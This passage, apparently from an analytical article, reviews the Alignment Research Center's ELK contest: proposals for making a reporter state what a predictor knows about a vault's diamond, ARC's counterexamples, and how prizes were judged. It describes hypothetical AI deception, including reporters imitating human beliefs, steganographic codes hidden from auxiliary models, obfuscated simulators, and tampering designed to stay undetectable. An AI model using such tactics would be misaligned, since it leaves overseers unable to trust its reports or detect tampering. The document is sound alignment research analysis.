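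The penalties fail in the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues still thought they were useful in practice. If someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter will probably repeat what a human would believe, so a single unexpected warning deserves attention. The group was also no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental obstacle, since several penalties had dealt with the simplest human simulator. The Alignment Research Center later reported that most contest entries explored approaches it had also considered.

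### Outside proposals and the retroactive prizes

Other researchers looked for ways to expose the tampering itself. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano restated ideas from David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and a fourth researcher, and described how each could fail.

One idea is to hide some sensors from the predictor during training and show their readings to the humans who write the labels. A human simulator could adapt by predicting every sensor's reading and then answering as a human who had seen them all would. It could work out where the extra sensors are, perhaps from what it knows about their owner's past actions. If it were unsure whether a sensor existed, it could include it anyway.

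A stronger version places sensors at random and trains a model to turn a description of any sensor into its reading. Humans could then ask for readings from sensors that nobody has installed. But every description in training refers to a real sensor. If the model can detect that a described sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as merely a strange input and forecast accordingly. Even a sensible forecast might not help, because an AI that finds and corrupts every real sensor would have corrupted this one too, so the correct forecast may be the corrupted reading.

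Humans could also ask another AI for an experiment that would show that something is wrong, such as building an X-ray machine to look into the room. This fails if the vault's AI has corrupted the recording instruments or the machinery that runs the experiment. The experiment could also stage convincing signs of trouble in a normal room. One might look for short experiments, on the assumption that revealing old tampering is quicker than faking signs of it. Christiano imagines an AI that can spend $10N+100$ steps on tampering that takes $N$ steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps can be exposed in 10, but tampering that took 1,100 steps takes 100 to expose. He reckons that faking a suspicious scene would take fewer than 100, so the most thoroughly corrupted room would look safer than a normal one.

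The last idea is that humans who recognise clumsy tampering could reject any plan that starts the same way, since secret tampering may begin with the same steps. Christiano describes an AI that first commits itself to its next 50,000 actions. It installs a device that cuts power to its motors unless a hash (a short code calculated from the whole sequence) matches the code it chose at the start. If someone changes action 34,279 to make the tampering visible, the device stops the AI and no tampering takes place, so there is no visible version of the plan for humans to recognise.

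In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, a reader proposed measuring how far a state in the machine's model is from each state in the human's model by comparing what the two models forecast under every possible action. A machine state close to a familiar human state would be judged the same way, and a machine state far from every human state would raise a warning. ARC replied with a case in which the camera and controls are connected to a box that simulates the human's own model of a safe vault. The machine's forecasts then match the human's perfectly, so the distance is zero.

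The reader objected that a predictor in that state no longer knows of the difference, and that a search for good plans would be unlikely to find such a narrow route. ARC answered that the predictor had to understand the tampering to forecast the step into the box. It added that the box is always about equally hard to reach, while actually protecting the diamond gets harder as the tasks do. ARC seems to have the better argument about what the predictor knows, though it was not at all confident that this type of proposal must fail.

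Kumar asked in the same thread whether people can call the diamond's presence unambiguous if no observation would settle it. The reply was that one can describe a simple universe in which the diamond is plainly missing but the inhabitants could never find out. ARC needed this distinction because, if a fact counted as clear only when humans could eventually check it, the worst kinds of tampering would fall outside the problem.

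ARC gave Dalrymple, Kumar and Maxwell retroactive prizes even though it could defeat their ideas. Christiano does not credit Yonadav Shavit, the fourth winner, in his post.

### The nine features

In its contest post, the Alignment Research Center built the lesson of the data strategies into its starting assumption that the predictor knows something even assisted humans don't. The table pairs each of the nine features ARC added with the strategy that feature mainly defeats.

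| Feature of the situation | Strategy it defeats |
|---|---|
| 1. Translating between the two nets can be arbitrarily complex | Penalty on complexity |
| 2. The human net is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin | Penalty on complexity |
| 3. Single human concepts depend on a fixed share of an arbitrarily large predictor | Penalty on computing time |
| 4. The human simulator can do good enough inference cheaply | Penalty on computing time |
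| 5. The predictor can work out what humans will believe before it knows the truth | Penalty on late variables |
| 6. The predictor's huge net has a description shorter than the human net | Penalty on fitting many predictors |
| 7. The predictor foresees tampering where humans see nothing suspicious | Extra and hypothetical sensors |
| 8. After some tampering, no further action reveals that anything is wrong | New experiments |
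| 9. Some undetectable tampering has no similarity that humans can recognise to the detectable kind | Resemblance to visible tampering |

Features 3 and 4 together produce the invented example above, in which one reporter's penalty stays fixed while the other's grows. Features 2 and 6 seem to conflict, since one makes the predictor's net more complicated than the human one and the other makes it simpler to describe. Both can hold in a world with simple laws and countless atoms, which is why the objection about starting conditions matters. An entrant who showed that no realistic predictor has both features would have broken the list without inventing a new penalty.

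ARC didn't give inconsistency its own feature, but the fourth feature covers part of it. That feature supposes that a human questioner can't think of questions that force the human simulator into hard inference. It has an exception, since ARC could not rule out that the person designing the algorithm would find a trick for generating such questions.

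## Entries that rewarded informative answers

The human simulator uses almost nothing from the predictor's internal state, and many entrants tried to penalise it for that. When the footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, only the direct translator's answers differ between the two cases, so they carry information that the footage lacks.

Entrants found several ways to reward this extra information, and the Alignment Research Center described a bad reporter that defeats each of them. It still paid at least $5,000 for some of these entries and gave others an honorable mention of $1,000.

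### Rewarding variety

The simplest entries rewarded the reporter for varied answers. They measured variety by how hard the answers were to predict, or by how much the answers changed when the predictor's state changed. Let $o$ stand for everything a human can see of a situation, meaning the footage and the actions, and let $z$ again be the predictor's internal state. A reward for unpredictable answers is then a reward for a high value of

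$$H\big(R(z,q) \mid o\big),$$

the entropy of the reporter's answer given $o$. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain somebody who knows $o$ would still be about the answer. For the human simulator it is zero, since $o$ settles what a human would say.

ARC's breaker replies with a reporter that does the same inference as the human simulator to work out how probable a human would find each possible world. The reporter then picks one of these worlds at random, in proportion to its probability, and answers as if that world were real. It uses $z$ as a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so a small change anywhere in $z$ can produce a different world and different answers.

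This reporter still matches the training labels, because the easy questions that humans label have the same answers in nearly every world it might pick. On other questions it does at least as well as the direct translator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans are evenly split on ten unrelated yes-or-no questions about a scene, and that the true answer to each is yes in 90% of situations with this footage. Truthful answers then have an entropy of about 0.47 bits each, or 4.7 bits in all, while random answers have the maximum of 10 bits, so training would favour the random answers. If the tampering is undetectable, almost every world that a human finds plausible still contains the diamond, so the reporter will almost always say that the diamond is safe.

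ARC gave the best of these entries honorable mentions because it regarded the counterexample as already listed. None of the nine features involves random answers, though. The list includes a world in which simulating a human takes far less computation than translating, and in that world picking a random answer also takes less. ARC had also warned entrants that the breaker would "get what you train for", and here the training rewards variety. So the breaker could describe a reporter not on the list without changing the situation.

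### Rewarding usefulness to another AI

The largest family of winning entries, with 16 of the 29 that ARC's results sort into families, tried to reward the reporter only for informative answers. These entries proposed training an auxiliary model to do some task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when its answers helped. Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky of ARC's board each submitted one, and Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar submitted one together. *ELK first round contest winners* had already announced a $10,000 prize for Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, whom ARC later listed in this family.

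In the most common version, the auxiliary model tried to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. Other entrants had it predict future observations, or act in the physical world by tampering with sensors or defending them. Some gave it only a few answers, while others let it question the reporter freely until it had a nearly complete picture of the situation in human terms.

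One way to write the common version is as a penalty on the reporter. Let $\mathcal{A}_T$ be the set of auxiliary models that take at most $T$ steps, and let $\ell$ measure the error of a guess:

$$\Omega(R) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}_T} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(A(o, R(z,q_1), \dots, R(z,q_m)),\, z\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is the average error that the best auxiliary model makes when it guesses $z$ from the visible facts $o$ and the reporter's $m$ answers. If two reporters match the labels equally well, training favours the one whose answers allow better guesses.

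ARC considered the idea most plausible when the auxiliary model has limited computation. Without the limit $T$, the random reporter might do well, because its answers depend on $z$ and the auxiliary model could run the reporter on every possible state and keep the states that produce the answers it was given. Even if the state had only 60 variables with two values each, that would mean checking more than a billion billion states, and a model limited to a billion steps could check fewer than one in a billion. The auxiliary model can use truthful answers without this search. For example, if the direct translator says that a robber has put a screen in front of the camera, the auxiliary model can immediately guess many of the variables that describe the screen and the light reaching the lens.

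The answers have to help an AI, because rewarding answers that help a human favours the wrong reporter. ARC considered rewarding answers that help a human predict future video, and found that the human simulator gives better ones. It already has the predicted video and describes a world in which a human would expect exactly that video. After undetectable tampering, a human told that the diamond is on the pedestal will correctly predict that the camera shows a diamond, while one told only that the diamond has gone will probably predict an empty pedestal.

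An entrant could penalise the time the human simulator takes to compute the future video before it answers. ARC replied that this leads back to the fifth feature on its list, since the predictor may compute what the human will believe before it computes the truth.

### Codes hidden in the answers

Training rewards the reporter for any answer, true or false, that helps the auxiliary model. The breaker can therefore suppose that the two models develop a private code. ARC calls this steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

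The reporter can hide a message in the wording of its answers. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "There is a diamond on the pedestal" mean the same thing to a human, but the reporter could choose between them according to whether some variable in $z$ is 0 or 1, transmitting one bit with each such choice.

A code can also use questions that the reporter can answer and humans can't. If nobody watching the video can tell what colour the robber's van is, the reporter can say "blue" whenever a certain variable is 1, and no label will contradict it. In the example with ten questions, such a code could carry 10 bits, while the true answers carry 4.7. ARC noted that the code has this advantage unless the true answers already have the maximum entropy. Limiting the auxiliary model's computation doesn't help either, because the code is easy to read.

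ARC believed that these channels are "essentially always available". It gave only an honorable mention to any entry that a simple code of this kind could defeat.

The prize-winning entries tried to close the channels. Some removed the choice of wording from the answers, or asked only questions with a few possible replies, such as yes and no. To deal with invented answers, entrants required consistency. For example, a reporter that says the van is blue and then denies that there was a van is penalised. Christiano and colleagues had compared a reporter's answers across many situations to catch suspicious patterns, and these entries used a similar check to make the code harder to compute.

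The check makes a code harder to use because the reporter can no longer choose each answer separately. It has to find an entire world that a human would think plausible and whose description also spells out the message, a search the direct translator doesn't have to do. If the reporter draws plausible worlds at random until one fits, a message of $k$ bits takes about $2^k$ draws on average, which is roughly a thousand for 10 bits and a billion for 30.

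ARC accepted that there may be no practical way to write such a code, so it imagined situations in which writing one is easy. In its simplest example, the reporter describes what is happening on the dark side of the moon. These answers are unrelated to anything else the humans ask, so the reporter can encode a message in them without contradicting itself. An entrant can fix this by leaving out questions unrelated to the vault.

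ARC thought that less obvious versions would survive this fix. If someone is tampering with the camera, or a human merely thinks someone might be, the footage leaves many questions open, such as who interfered with it, when, and what has happened in the room since. Whether there is any tampering is also an open question, so the reporter can use that answer as part of the code too. If the owner asked whether the camera was working, the reply might depend on the voltage in some wire that the auxiliary model was trying to guess.

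After ARC published this counterexample, one entrant continued the exchange with *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, which proposed making a model write notes about the future state of the world at every step of a plan. The entrant intended this to remove the problem of the moon and asked readers to look for counterexamples. Notes from successive steps would have to agree, which seems to leave less room for a code. It is less clear that the notes would help after tampering, when a false history of the room could be as coherent as the true one.

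ARC's prize strategies included a related idea, with no winner named for it, in which honest answers help the predictor itself. The predictor runs for a while, and the reporter translates its state into human terms. Another AI, which may be better at human-style reasoning than any human, works out what follows. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor uses it to finish its forecast. This could save the predictor some work if the reporter is a direct translator, but not if it is a human simulator, which has to do the human-style reasoning itself to produce its description.

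ARC's counterexample is a false description that gets even more work out of the other AI. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, the reporter can describe a room where a computer in the corner is running that calculation and its output determines what happens next. The other AI then spends most of its time on the calculation, and the description has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

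### Looking for a model of human behaviour

Another group of entries tried to detect the human simulator by looking for the model of human reasoning it must contain. They proposed comparing the reporter with a model already known to predict human behaviour. One version trains an auxiliary model to predict what humans will do from the reporter's activations. If the auxiliary model succeeds, the reporter may be a human simulator. Another version measures how much the reporter must change before it predicts human behaviour well, and a third looks for structural similarities between the reporter and the known model.

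The comparison can't use the training questions, because an honest reporter also predicts how humans answer those. Entrants therefore needed other human behaviour to predict, such as answers to questions humans are unsure about, which the training set leaves out, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest post described a simpler entry of this sort that had not won a prize. It deliberately trains an extra component to be a human simulator, by penalising it for reporting that the diamond is gone when humans would have believed a lie. Training then penalises the reporter for using about as much computation as the simulator. A bad reporter could probably avoid this penalty by running useless extra steps.

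ARC's counterexample to all of these entries was an obfuscated human simulator. An obfuscated program gives the same outputs as the original, but nobody can easily work out how it does so or use its parts for something else. In the extreme form, which cryptographers call indistinguishability obfuscation, the program would be useless for almost anything except running it on inputs and reading the outputs. ARC noted that many people think such obfuscation is possible, and thought that simpler obfuscation would defeat each of the concrete proposals it had received.

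A disguised human simulator contains a model of people, but extracting that model could be harder than training a new one from scratch. The tests for similarity would then give the same result for the disguised simulator as for the direct translator. The disguise costs something, but ARC's list allows the simulator an advantage of any size. Let $S$ be the number of operations the human simulator needs per question, $D$ the number the direct translator needs, and $c$ the factor by which the disguise slows the simulator down. Then a penalty on computing time still favours the bad reporter whenever

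$$cS < D.$$

In the earlier example with a predictor of 10 trillion nodes, $S$ was 2 million and $D$ was 10 billion. If a disguise makes the simulator a thousand times slower, it needs 2 billion operations, still a fifth of what the direct translator needs.

Obfuscation also defeats two entries that tried to repair the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. A bad reporter had escaped that penalty by checking which predictor it was attached to. The two entries also penalised reporters that are easy to convert into ones that work with many predictors, and deleting the check would convert the bad reporter in this way. But nobody can find the check if the reporter is obfuscated.

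ARC listed these entries among the honorable mentions without explaining why their counterexample had not earned them a prize. The reason may be that ARC's argument begins from a human simulator that is much simpler and faster than direct translation, a case already on the list. ARC had given this reason for the entries that rewarded variety, but did not explicitly apply it here.

### Whether the line is principled

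Under the rule in the Alignment Research Center's original announcement, a prize depended on whether the breaker had to specify something new about the test case to beat the entry. In the game, the breaker describes the test case first and the bad reporter later. Read literally, the rule gives no prize if the breaker can beat an entry by putting a new bad reporter into the same test case. ARC never stated the rule in exactly these terms, but its awards mostly fit this reading.

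| Bad reporter | What the breaker must add to the old situation | ARC's reason | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a random plausible world | Nothing | Already listed | Honorable mention |
| Hides a code in wording or uncheckable answers | Nothing | Channel essentially always available | Honorable mention |
| Hides a code in a consistent world | Plausible worlds in which a code is easy to write | Substantive additional assumption | Prize |
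| Is a disguised human simulator | A cheap enough disguise | None stated | Honorable mention |

The simple codes seem to be valid counterexamples. The reporter can hide a code in its wording because the entry lets it choose its words, and in uncheckable answers because the predictor knows things that humans don't, which is the premise of the problem. Neither code depends on any further fact about the world. But to hide a code in a consistent world, the reporter needs facts that it can change without disturbing its other answers, and there might be too few of them if almost everything people could ask about were closely connected.

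ARC's own description makes this assumption look smaller than its award implies. ARC wrote that situations involving tampering "necessarily" leave many facts open, and undetectable tampering was already on the list. The random reporter, which ARC also treated as covered by the list, turns a seed into a plausible world. If it used a message instead of the seed, the world it picked would carry that message.

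The auxiliary model would still have to decode the message. The reporter could choose its answers one at a time, working out after each which replies to the next question a human would still find plausible. The auxiliary model could then repeat these steps to recover the message, provided it had time to do the same inference. Under the fourth feature on ARC's list, inference in the human's model takes little compute, so one could argue that defeating the winning entries required no new assumption.

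That reading probably takes the fourth feature too far. The feature makes inference easy to compute only to the extent that the human simulator needs it to answer questions as well as the direct translator, and it makes an exception for tricks that generate harder questions. A consistency check could be such a trick, since a code that passes it requires good inference about every question the check might include. ARC could therefore reasonably treat the claim that codes are easy to compute as a further assumption, though a strict judge could have decided the other way.

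The disguised simulator is harder to fit to the rule. The list contains nothing about obfuscation, and ARC supported the general version of its objection with a claim that researchers consider plausible but have not established. One can defend the award by saying that obfuscation is a fact about programs, which doesn't vary from one imagined world to another, and that simple disguises were enough against the entries ARC had received. But the entrants had forced the breaker to rely on a claim that none of the published counterexamples used, and ARC did not say why it was less substantive than the one about codes.

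Even where ARC gave its reasons, versions of the same proposal could earn different prizes. An entrant who suggested rewarding the reporter for helping an auxiliary model could expect $1,000 if the reporter answered in free text, but could earn $5,000 or more if the proposal restricted the answers to yes or no and checked them for consistency.

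## Entries that restricted how the reporter uses the predictor

Other entrants restricted how the reporter arrives at its answers, rather than rewarding it for informative ones. They limited how sharply the answers may change with the predictor's state, or how much of that state the reporter may read. These limits don't require a correct answer, so training can apply them even to tampering that no human can label. The Alignment Research Center sorts nine winning entries of this kind into three families.

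### A screen that goes up faster each time

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award listed in *ELK first round contest winners*, for proposing to require that the reporter be continuous, meaning that a small change in the world should change its answers only slightly.

ARC explains the idea with a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond behind it. The screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in place. It takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. If the camera records 500 frames a second, the frames are 0.002 seconds apart. On the ninth attempt the screen takes about 0.004 seconds, so the camera catches it on its way up. On the tenth it takes slightly less than 0.002 seconds and can go up entirely between two frames, so people notice nothing.

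The direct translator gives almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened in both. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then suddenly reports it safe. ARC attributes this jump to the human simulator reasoning backwards, from what the camera shows to the state of the world. That inference can jump even if the observation varies smoothly with the world. For example, the hour hand of a clock moves smoothly, but the time someone reads from it jumps from just under twelve hours past noon to zero.

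Humans can label the ninth attempt correctly but not the tenth. If training penalises abrupt changes, a reporter that gets the ninth right has to pay for getting the tenth wrong, so the penalty extends a good label past the limit of what people can see. One version takes pairs of predictor states $z$ and $z'$ that lie close together and measures how far apart the answers are:

$$\Omega(R) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,z'\text{ close}}\Big[\big|R(z,q) - R(z',q)\big|\Big]$$

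ARC suggests using questions whose answers people expect to vary smoothly, such as where an object is or which way it faces. A yes-or-no question would be a poor choice because even an honest answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" flips when the diamond slides over the edge. If the robber carries the diamond four metres away and $q$ asks for its distance from the pedestal, the direct translator answers 4 both times and adds nothing to the penalty, while the human simulator answers 4 and then 0.

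Marks's penalty relies on similarity between the predictor's states, and no human has to recognise that similarity. This may explain why the ninth feature on ARC's list did not rule out the proposal. That feature is that some undetectable tampering has no human-recognisable similarity to detectable tampering.

### When nearby states describe different worlds

The proposal needs the predictor to place similar situations close together, and ARC's counterexample is a predictor that doesn't, such as one that describes the world with a set of sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one word, so the two states are close although the situations are very different. The direct translator is penalized because it has to change its answer between them, but if the footage is the same in both cases, the human simulator gives the same answer and isn't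 penalized.

Entrants who rewarded sensitivity to the predictor's state wanted the reporter to distinguish between states that differ only slightly, which a continuity penalty discourages. An entrant who combined the two ideas would need a way to tell which small differences matter, and finding one is close to solving the original problem.

One repair is to make the predictor learn a smoother representation, for example one in which the observations vary continuously with the state. It is unclear whether such a representation exists in general. The repair also interferes with the predictor's training, which counted against a proposal under the contest's competitiveness condition.

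ARC considers another difficulty more straightforward. The properties that one might use to enforce smoothness can themselves jump. For example, a slight increase in the momentum of a ball thrown at a wall can determine whether it hits the top and bounces back or clears the wall and lands on the far side. An honest reporter has to describe that jump, so it is penalized too, and the result depends on which reporter jumps more. ARC had not seen or found a definition of continuity under which the direct translator is the smoother reporter.

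This does not prove that no such definition exists. A predictor that stores positions as numbers might behave much more like the screen example than like a set of sentences, and Marks's penalty could work on it. It mattered for the prize that none of the nine published features concerns smoothness. In its contest post, ARC said that, besides Bayes nets, it considered predictors that deduce conclusions from premises generated by a neural network, which resembles the set of sentences. But every feature on the list describes Bayes nets, so the breaker had to say something new about the test case.

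An anonymous commenter, throwaway8238, liked continuity as an area to explore but objected more generally that any notion of it "requires asserting a structure onto the reporter". The objection is fair in that somebody has to choose a measure of closeness, but ARC's counterexample concerns the predictor's structure more than the reporter's.

### A map that preserves predictions

Viteri's *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK* made a related proposal, which won $10,000 in the first round. ARC's final results don't place it in any family. Training looks for a map $F$ from the machine's states of knowledge to human ones, rather than a reporter that answers questions. $F$ is chosen so that translating a state and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then translating.

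Let $P_M$ be the machine's prediction step and $P_H$ the human's, leaving out the observations that each receives. Starting from a machine state $s$, one can predict first and then translate, which gives $F(P_M(s))$, or translate first and then predict as a human would, which gives $P_H(F(s))$. Training makes the distance between these two human states small:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(F(P_M(s)),\; P_H(F(s))\big)$$

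The distance is the smallest number of human prediction steps that lead from one state to the other. A further term penalises disagreements that matter to what people value. Viteri conjectured that the map would keep the overall shape of the machine's model as far as possible, and would favour merging machine states over separating neighbouring ones. This resembles continuity, except that closeness depends on how states lead to one another.

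Structure alone can leave the translation undecided. If the only states are "diamond" and "no diamond", a map that swaps them fits as well as the correct one. If the states are whole numbers and each step adds one, a map that shifts everything by seven also fits perfectly. Viteri assumed that real models have enough connections between states to rule out such wrong maps. He also worried at first that training might send every machine state to a single human state that never changes, such as the heat death of the universe. He decided that such a map would not work, because a person who believes in the heat death and then sees a sun changes their mind.

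Viteri considered each of ARC's nine features. He expected the map to separate the cases when no later action reveals the tampering, but he was unsure. ARC had already answered a similar measure of distance with the example of a box that feeds the camera and controls a simulation of the human's model. A map that sends the boxed state to "the vault is safe" would have no error, because both orders then give the same forecast. Viteri conceded more on the ninth feature. He thought that if the tampering would fool a human for even one prediction step, the map would learn a "white lie", a false human state that still gives correct forecasts.

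A strict judge could have rejected the entry based on Viteri's own description of it. ARC did not publish its reasons for accepting the entry. It had reserved some awards for entries that were interesting in other ways, and Mark Xu had asked Viteri by email for the changes that appear in the revised version.

### Reading less of the predictor

The penalty on late-computed variables tried to exploit the human simulator's need for the predicted footage. ARC's results list Bryan Chen, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova, Thane Ruthenis and Holden Karnofsky for finding other ways to do this. Shakhova had won $5,000 in the first round, and Hilton $10,000 for one proposal and $5,000 for another with Holly Mandel. Karnofsky would have received $15,000 for his proposals, but his seat on ARC's board made him ineligible.

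Some entries penalised the reporter for the number of variables it reads. Others trained a second model, the reconstructor, to predict parts of the footage from the activations the reporter sees. If the reconstructor succeeds, the reporter has probably read enough to work out what a human would see, so training penalises the reporter. Others changed the reporter's architecture so that it has to do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor. Still others gave each of many reporters a random part of the predictor, in the hope that some would be honest. Many entries combined these ideas, and ARC sorted the entries by who or what selects the activations.

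If the reporter chooses which of the predictor's variables to read afresh for each question, ARC's counterexample is a reporter that works out what the human will believe from fewer variables than it would need to find the truth. Suppose the robber has replaced the camera feed with a recording. One variable that registers the replacement may be enough to predict that people will think the diamond is safe, while finding out where the diamond went may take forty variables that track the robber. A reporter that looks for a small set of variables sufficient for either task reads the one variable and answers "safe". The human's belief and the truth agree in training, so this reporter's answers match the labels. Penalizing the reporter for how well a reconstructor can recover the video from the variables it reads doesn't help if the single variable reveals almost nothing about individual frames.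 The forty honest variables may reveal more about what the camera recorded and so incur the larger penalty.

An entrant can prevent this short cut by fixing in advance a small set of activations for each question. This would suit a predictor that simulates the room point by point, since the answer to a question about the pedestal would always be in the same region. But ARC imagines a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. Where it stores a fact may depend on which other facts it noticed first, or on essentially random details. If the claim about the diamond could be in any of 10,000 places and the reporter may read only 100 fixed ones, it finds the claim one time in a hundred. To find facts in such a list, the reporter has to choose what to read as it goes along, which allows the short cut again.

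Random selection fails if the human simulator needs far fewer activations than the direct translator. A simple model shows why. Suppose that the owner trains a thousand reporters and gives each a random share $p$ of the activations. The direct translator needs $t$ particular activations and the human simulator needs $s$ different ones. For about one reporter in the thousand to receive everything that translation needs, the share has to satisfy $p^t = 1/1000$. The chance that this reporter also has everything the human simulator needs is then

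$$p^s = 10^{-3s/t}.$$

If translation takes 10 activations and simulation takes 1,000, the owner can hide half of the predictor, and the chance that a reporter can also simulate is practically zero. The method then works well. If translation takes 1,000 and simulation takes 10, the owner has to show each reporter 99.3% of the activations, and the chance rises to 93%. If translation takes 100,000 and simulation still takes 10, it is 99.9%. In the last two cases, a reporter that could translate could almost certainly simulate, so training would not favor honesty.

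ARC acknowledged that cleverer patterns of hiding might be quantitatively stronger than the other restrictions, but thought the same counterexamples would defeat them.

### Deciding when two counterexamples are the same

The fifth feature on ARC's list already described a predictor that can work out what people will believe before it knows the truth. The shortcut that defeats a reporter free to choose which activations it uses is clearly similar. ARC wrote that the two are "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure", and called it a little ambiguous whether such entries deserved a prize.

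What they share, and where they differ, is easier to see with a general cost. For a situation $x$, let $B(x)$ be the cheapest set of the predictor's variables that settles what a human will believe, and $T(x)$ the cheapest set that settles the truth. Let $c$ be the cost that the penalty assigns to a set. The bad reporter gains whenever

$$c\big(B(x)\big) < c\big(T(x)\big),$$

and the entries differed from ARC's earlier penalty only in their choice of $c$.

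| How the penalty measures cost | What the breaker has to assume | On the published list |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to produce the variables | The belief is settled earlier than the truth | Yes |
| Number of variables | Fewer variables settle the belief | No |
| How well a reconstructor recovers the footage | The variables that settle the belief reveal less footage | No |

None of these assumptions implies another. The predictor might determine the belief early but spread it over a thousand variables, and determine the truth late but store it in one. Then the old penalty favours the bad reporter, while a penalty on the number of variables favours the good one. So on a literal reading, the breaker did have to specify something new.

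ARC's list somewhat supports this reading. Its first two features are about how translation can be more complex than the human's model, and the next two are about how it can take more computation than simulating a human. These pairs also have the same structure but measure different things, and ARC listed them separately.

There is also a good argument for the opposite view. If penalizing a new quantity is enough to win, entrants can keep inventing quantities, and the breaker can defeat each entry by making the same assumption about a different one. ARC decided the awards by whether the breaker needed a *substantive* additional assumption. Anyone who accepts that the belief can be settled earlier has little reason to deny that it can sometimes be settled by fewer variables, so the simplest of these entries should probably have lost.

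ARC never had to choose in general, because most of the proposals had other components that needed a more complex counterexample. It didn't say how it treated the other proposals.

The simplest entry may have had a worse problem. Under the third feature, a single human concept can depend on a fixed share of an arbitrarily large predictor. In the earlier example with 10 trillion nodes, the direct translator had to read 10 billion, while the human simulator read at most 2 million. A penalty on the number of variables read would favour the human simulator there, and the breaker could construct this counterexample from the published list alone. ARC doesn't make this argument, but it seems to follow.

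It also suggests a more exact test of sameness, which is whether a proposal's failure follows from the published features alone. Asking only whether failure is compatible with those features would be far too strict. A situation with all nine could have almost any other feature as well, so the breaker could call every new assumption a detail of an old situation, and only a complete solution could win. Under the more exact test, the third feature is enough to defeat counting variables, but the nine features together don't defeat the reconstructor, so it earns a prize.

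Counting imagined worlds instead of arguments gives yet another total, because ARC used nearly the same imagined predictor, one that stores sentences or claims, against both Marks's penalty and the fixed sets of activations. It defeats the penalty because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and it defeats the fixed sets because nobody can say where a claim will be stored.

A dispute after the results turned on a similar comparison. One entrant had received an honorable mention for a reporter that works in reverse. A generative model learns which predictor states $z$ go with a question $Q$ and an answer $A$, with a penalty on complexity. To answer a question, it compares the possible answers by Bayes' rule:

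$$P(A \mid Q, z) \propto P(A \mid Q)\,P(z \mid Q, A)$$

The entrant first thought ARC had rejected this entry because of the reporter that answers at random, and argued that the objection didn't apply. ARC replied that it had grouped the entry with those that help another AI, where hidden codes are the main problem. The entrant answered that a code would only make the model worse, because a model trained to assign high probability to the states that occur does best by matching their true distribution.

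ARC then realized it had been looking at a different submission by the same entrant. It agreed that the idea looked more promising than the versions that hidden codes defeat. Its remaining worry was something like the old counterexample to the penalty on late variables, but ARC had not yet described this problem formally and thought this entry was somewhat harder to break. By contrast, *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* accepts ARC's counterexample to its proposal, hidden information in readable notes, as "the biggest flaw".

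The entrant who disputed the verdict seems to have had a valid point about hidden codes. The choice between an honorable mention and a prize could have depended on whether the replacement objection was a new counterexample or an old one in a new setting. ARC had avoided the same question with the activation limits.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an anonymous entrant called "P" who had won $10,000 in the first round, proposed a different way to keep information from the reporter. They would train a compressor model to rewrite the predictor's whole state in a shorter form $y$, rather than pick out some of its activations, and the reporter would receive only $y$.

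The compressor is trained to produce a $y$ that lets the reporter answer a large set of questions but doesn't reveal the footage in detail. Training can do this by making $y$ as small as possible, or by penalising the compressor when another model reconstructs the footage from $y$. An honest reporter should lose little, since it needs the facts and not the pixels. A human simulator would have less information about what the human saw, so imitating the human's belief would be harder. The compressor can also combine variables, which avoids the problem of picking a fixed set.

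The weakness is that the compressor still has access to everything. In ARC's counterexample, the compressor contains the human simulator, works out how probable a human would find each possible combination of answers to the questions, and writes down one combination in the shortest possible code. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome with probability $p$, so more probable outcomes get shorter descriptions. A combination that a human gives a one in two chance takes one bit, and one that a human gives a one in a thousand chance takes about ten.

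The resulting $y$ contains only the answers, so a model that tries to reconstruct the footage can learn no more than the answers imply. ARC notes that this compression does better than any that leaves translation to the reporter, because it discards every detail of the predictor's state that means nothing to a human. But $y$ also reproduces the human simulator's mistakes, so after undetectable tampering it will indicate that the diamond is safe.

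ARC was unsure whether any compressor could do this. The most naive method lists every possible world, but a hundred yes-or-no questions have about $10^{30}$ combinations of answers, far too many to list. ARC conceded that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". If training can't find the ideal code, it will produce the best approximation it can, which might be direct translation.

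In some cases the compressor can avoid the listing. It could encode the answers one at a time, using the probability of each given the ones before it, which takes a hundred inferences for a hundred questions. As with hidden codes that have to pass a consistency check, it is doubtful that the fourth feature on ARC's list makes each inference fast enough. ARC mentioned that tricks requiring little computation exist in some settings and counted their availability as a further pessimistic assumption, so the entries won.

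The doubt about the counterexample in effect helped the entrants, although the counterexample still defeated the strategy by the stricter standard of ARC's own research. A builder who could show that the code can't be approximated with little computation would have done much to revive the proposal. ARC guessed that, in practice, the best compressor would translate directly in some places and do something closer to imitating humans in others.

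## Entries built on interventions and on chains of reporters

The remaining two of ARC's six families of prize-winning proposals have four entries between them. Abram Demski proposed editing the predictor's state and checking how the reporter's answers change. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed training a reporter for each of a series of gradually stronger predictors.

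### Editing the predictor and asking again

The direct translator reads variables that the predictor computes to predict the footage. ARC tried to exploit this by penalizing reporters for using late variables, but the penalty failed because the predictor may compute early what humans will believe. Demski proposed using experiments instead. If an answer about the diamond comes from the variables that represent the diamond, changing those variables should change the rest of the forecast, and the reporter's other answers should change to match.

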